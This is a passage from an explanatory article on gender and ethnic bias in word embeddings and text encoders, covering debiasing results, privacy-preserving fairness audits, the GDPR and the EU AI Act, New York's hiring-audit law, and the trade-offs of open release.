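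For larger models, researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. *Gender Bias in BERT* (2023) compared 63 sentiment classifiers, found significant gender bias in all of them, and traced it mainly to the pretrained models. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) attributed bias mainly to the data users add in fine-tuning. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) cites six studies in which bias before fine-tuning didn't correlate with bias afterwards, but none of the six examined models that users adapt with prompts alone. *Bias after Prompting* found that biases do carry over in such models.

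The amount of retraining may explain much of this disagreement. When a model is fine-tuned, the new data can outweigh what it learned before, whereas a prompt leaves the model unchanged. A search engine that ranks stored vectors by cosine similarity doesn't retrain anything either, so the publisher's choices probably matter more there than in a classifier with its own training data. Yadav found that fine-tuning can change the measured bias, so a company that fine-tunes an encoder takes on more of the responsibility.

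### What publishers have done

ConceptNet, an open project that records common-sense relations between words, publishes word embeddings called Numberbatch. These are built partly from word2vec and GloVe, so they inherit biases from both. Since April 2017, the build has included a step, based on the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, that reduces several kinds of prejudice at once.

The tutorial repeats its experiment with these vectors. It measures ethnic bias with an F-value, the ratio of the variation in names' scores between ethnic groups to the variation within them. Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, tested the same three sources of vectors independently. RNSB, the measure that Liao and colleagues later used, starts from the probability that a classifier gives to a group's name being a negative word. If pᵢ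 is group i's share of the total over t groups, then

RNSB = Σ pᵢ log(t × pᵢ)

which is 0 when all the groups have equal shares.

| Vectors | Sentiment accuracy | F-value, names | RNSB, nationality | RNSB, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.0 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| word2vec | 94.3% | 15.6 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Numberbatch does best on every measure, which is good evidence that a publisher can reduce this kind of bias. The measures rank GloVe and word2vec differently, so a user choosing between those two would learn little from either test alone. Both tests train on the same list of positive and negative words, and neither measures jobs or gender. RNSB depends only on the ratios between groups' probabilities, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 for two groups give the same score, 0.13, as probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02.

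The tutorial concludes from Numberbatch's higher accuracy that there is no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. This conclusion goes too far, because the gain may come from ConceptNet knowledge that the other vectors lack. A fair test would compare Numberbatch with and without the debiasing step.

Luminoso, the company behind Numberbatch, later called the term "de-biasing" somewhat overpromising, because prejudice can still enter at other stages. A user can also undo the correction by accident, as Liao and colleagues did, as measured by RNSB, when they added noise to the ConceptNet vectors.

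Publishers also make ordinary mistakes. ConceptNet's *Bugfix* reports that the English-only file of the April 2017 vectors had the wrong words attached to its rows. The project tested its vectors but not every file it exported. Looking up the nearest neighbours of a few common words would have revealed the error.

Many publishers now add a model card, a short document that describes a model's training data, intended uses and known weaknesses. The ConceptNet download page lists the sources of the vectors, links to the bias tests and recommends a version, which is more than many users get. But it offers vectors in 78 languages, and both tests used English words, so they are weak evidence about a hiring system in Polish. A more useful card would include the word lists, the results for each group and language, and a harmless association as a control. It would also record whether anyone had rotated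 the vectors or added noise, since users can't correct for a change they don't know about.

### Why privacy makes auditing harder

An audit checks whether a system treats groups differently. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that the auditor may be a regulator, a consulting firm or a group of users. An outside auditor can often test a system without seeing its internal workings, but still needs to submit test cases and know which group each case belongs to. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a way to do this with few queries, assuming the auditor can submit cases and knows their groups.

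Group labels are often missing. *ConFit v2* (2025), a study of software that matches CVs to jobs, had gender data for only about 15% of the CVs, because candidates chose whether to give it. Those who did may differ from the rest. Including gender in the training data widened the gender gap in the rankings, so an organization may need to collect gender for testing but keep it out of training.

Being unable to embed test sentences causes a different problem. In the earlier recruitment example, the average vectors were (0.6, 0.2) for women and (0.6, −0.2) for men, and the advertisement's vector was (0.9, −0.1). Men's average score was 0.04 higher. Now the agency applies a secret quarter turn and sends the employer the rotated vectors. The averages become (−0.2, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.6). If the employer embeds the advertisement with the public encoder and doesn't know about the rotation, it calculates

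women: 0.9 × (−0.2) + (−0.1) × 0.6 = −0.24
men: 0.9 × 0.2 + (−0.1) × 0.6 = 0.12

The gap appears to be 0.36, nine times its real size. If the employer had gender labels, it could still learn that the two averages are 0.4 apart, because rotation preserves distances. That is also the largest gap an advertisement vector of length 1 could produce, but the employer couldn't calculate the gap for a particular advertisement.

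The agency could solve this by supplying rotated vectors for a set of test words. But each one helps an attacker who knows the encoder work out the rotation. For vectors of 768 numbers, the attack in *SHARD* needs about 384 known vectors. A WEAT test with eight words in each of its four lists uses 32, so twelve such tests with different words would give the attacker enough. It would be safer for the agency to run the tests itself and send only the results.

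### When the noise exceeds the gap

Noise is a particular problem for small groups. An employer has shortlisted 20% of 10,000 applicants from a majority and 15% of 100 applicants from a minority, and an auditor wants to estimate the gap of five points. To protect applicants, the employer uses randomized response, reporting each person's true outcome with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and the opposite outcome otherwise. With ε = 1, p is 0.73. The auditor knows p and can correct for it on average:

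estimated rate = (reported rate − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Dividing by 2p − 1, which is 0.46 here, more than doubles the random error. The table compares the resulting error with the error from adding Laplace noise once to each group's total at the same ε. The figures are standard errors in percentage points, calculated as if the applicants were a sample from a larger pool.

| | Majority (10,000) | Minority (100) |
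|---|---|---|
| Exact counts | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Noise on each group's total | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Randomized response | 1.0 | 10.2 |

With randomized response, the error for the minority is twice the gap. Nearly a third of the time, the employer would appear to favour the minority. Reducing the error to 2.5 points would take about 1,700 minority applicants. Adding noise to the totals distorts the result much less, but someone has to hold the true records to calculate those totals. Even exact counts leave considerable doubt about a group of 100, so better privacy technology can't solve the whole problem.

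### Tests that expose less

The custodian, here the recruitment agency, is in the best position to test the embeddings for bias before release. It has the text and the encoder and, as He and colleagues point out, it already needs group labels if it wants to erase an attribute. But it has an interest in a good result and can choose a favourable test. It also may not know how the recipient will use the vectors.

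A trusted auditor who sees everything can avoid the first problem, but then another party holds sensitive data. Keeping the auditor away from the real data can lead to badly wrong conclusions. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a program on Californian census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. The gap between women and men in its predictions was 0.01. When they tested the same program on people from other states, their estimate of the gap was off by about 0.13 on average. Data from six of the states would have led an auditor to the wrong conclusion about the program.

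As a remedy, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the company run its model on its own records and release a differentially private version of the results, so the auditor never needs to query the model. The company can randomize each column or generate artificial records that preserve the relations between group, outcome and prediction. In the experiments, this gave much better estimates than an outside audit, but the outside audit was weak because it used made-up people whose characteristics were each chosen at random. The main results also used ε = 10, which offers little formal protection, and errors grew as ε fell. The method relies on the company to process its records honestly, and the researchers tested it on tables of personal data, not embeddings.

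Cryptography lets people calculate a group statistic without anyone seeing individual labels. In a simple version, each applicant codes their gender as 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, then splits the code into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, with sums wrapping around at 101 as hours do on a clock. The employer gets one number and the auditor gets the other.

| Shortlisted applicant | Employer's number | Auditor's number | Sum after wrapping |
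|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 62 | 1 |
| Second | 75 | 26 | 0 |
| Third | 12 | 90 | 1 |
| Total after wrapping | 26 | 77 | 2 |

The employer and the auditor each add up their own column and exchange only the totals, which together show that the shortlist includes two women. Neither learns which applicants are women unless the two pool their individual numbers. If the shortlist is very short, the total could still reveal an applicant's gender, so they should set a minimum group size or add noise to the total. The method gives roughly the accuracy in the middle row of the earlier table without anyone holding all the labels. It doesn't check whether applicants or the employer entered true information, and more complicated statistics take much more computation.

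For hiring, cryptographic counting seems the best choice when applicants will give their gender or ethnicity only if the employer can't see it. When the custodian already has those labels lawfully, an ordinary test with an outside check is simpler.

### When embeddings are personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and technology involved. A vector made from a named person's CV is personal data while the agency can link it to that person. It is still personal data if the agency deletes the name but keeps a code that leads back to the CV.

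On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on whether pseudonymized data are personal data for someone who receives them. The case was between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, an EU authority that deals with failing banks. The Board had sent the consultancy Deloitte comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. The Court held that such data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people they concern. But the Board could identify the shareholders and creditors, so it had to tell them about possible recipients when it collected their comments. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

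The ruling didn't concern embeddings, but applied to them, it suggests that the same vectors can be personal data for an agency and not for a database company. That would depend largely on whether the company can invert them. Since Morris and colleagues could recover most of the names in short hospital notes, a company that holds such vectors and can query the encoder would struggle to argue that it can't identify anyone. A secret rotation strengthens that argument only while the rotation remains hard to break.

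A table of word vectors is a different case because it is a product of training and has no entry for each document. Regulators differ on trained models. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model doesn't store personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, decided that each model needs its own assessment. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data from it, or obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. Private training can help a publisher show this, but a stated ε isn't enough by itself.

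The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not gender. An agency in the EU therefore has fewer legal obstacles to testing for gender bias than for ethnic bias, although it still needs a lawful reason to process the data.

### Rules for hiring software

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies software for recruiting people, filtering applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. It must also document the system and arrange for human oversight. An employer that uses the system has lighter duties, such as monitoring it and following the provider's instructions. An employer that substantially modifies the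 system can legally become its provider.

Someone who only publishes word embeddings has far fewer duties under the Act. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must normally agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs. The Act exempts those who release components under a free and open-source licence from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The provider is still responsible for bias that came from openly licensed embeddings, but may have no right to help from their publisher.

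Article 10(5) of the 2024 text lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also protect the data, delete them once the bias is corrected, and not give other parties access to them. This last condition favours testing by the provider itself. An outside auditor who needs individual records of ethnicity can't easily rely on the permission, which makes releasing group totals more attractive.

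The 2024 text of the AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the duties on hiring software. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest and extending the permission for bias correction to other AI systems and models and to the organizations that use them. Companies need to check the current consolidated text of the Act to see whether these changes were adopted.

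New York City's Local Law 144 regulates the employer's use of a tool instead of its development. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a ban on using automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. For tools that select candidates, the main measure is

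impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

The auditor calculates the ratio by sex, by ethnicity or race, and for combinations of the two. In the earlier example, the minority's ratio is 15 / 20 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The city's rules let the auditor omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The minority in the example makes up 1%, so the published summary might give its selection rate but no ratio.

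Neither law requires a WEAT score for the embeddings, which is sensible because such scores predict the behaviour of applications poorly. But the New York audit would detect a biased encoder only through its effect on one employer's results, and the vendor's other customers might never learn that the encoder was the cause.

### Open release or restricted access?

Supporters of open release can point out that some research on bias has depended on it. Sweeney and Najafian could compare GloVe, word2vec and Numberbatch because anyone could download them, and Gonen and Goldberg could show the limits of a debiasing method because its inventors had published their vectors. Outside researchers can look for biases that the publisher hadn't thought of. Open release also lets small organizations use an encoder they couldn't afford to train.

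The argument for restricting releases is that a publisher can't recall them. ConceptNet could replace its faulty file but not the copies on other people's computers, and a publisher that discovers a prejudice after release has the same problem. If the vectors represent people's documents, thieves can keep them until better inversion methods appear. A publisher that provides vectors through a paid service can correct them for all its customers at once and refuse some uses. But it can also change the vectors without notice, which may invalidate a customer's earlier bias test.

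The case for openness is stronger for word vectors and encoders trained on public text, because outside tests have repeatedly found faults in them and the release contains no vectors of individual people's documents. Releasing vectors of CVs or medical notes is closer to releasing the documents themselves. Their custodian should normally keep these vectors and let approved auditors submit a limited number of test queries that return only group results.
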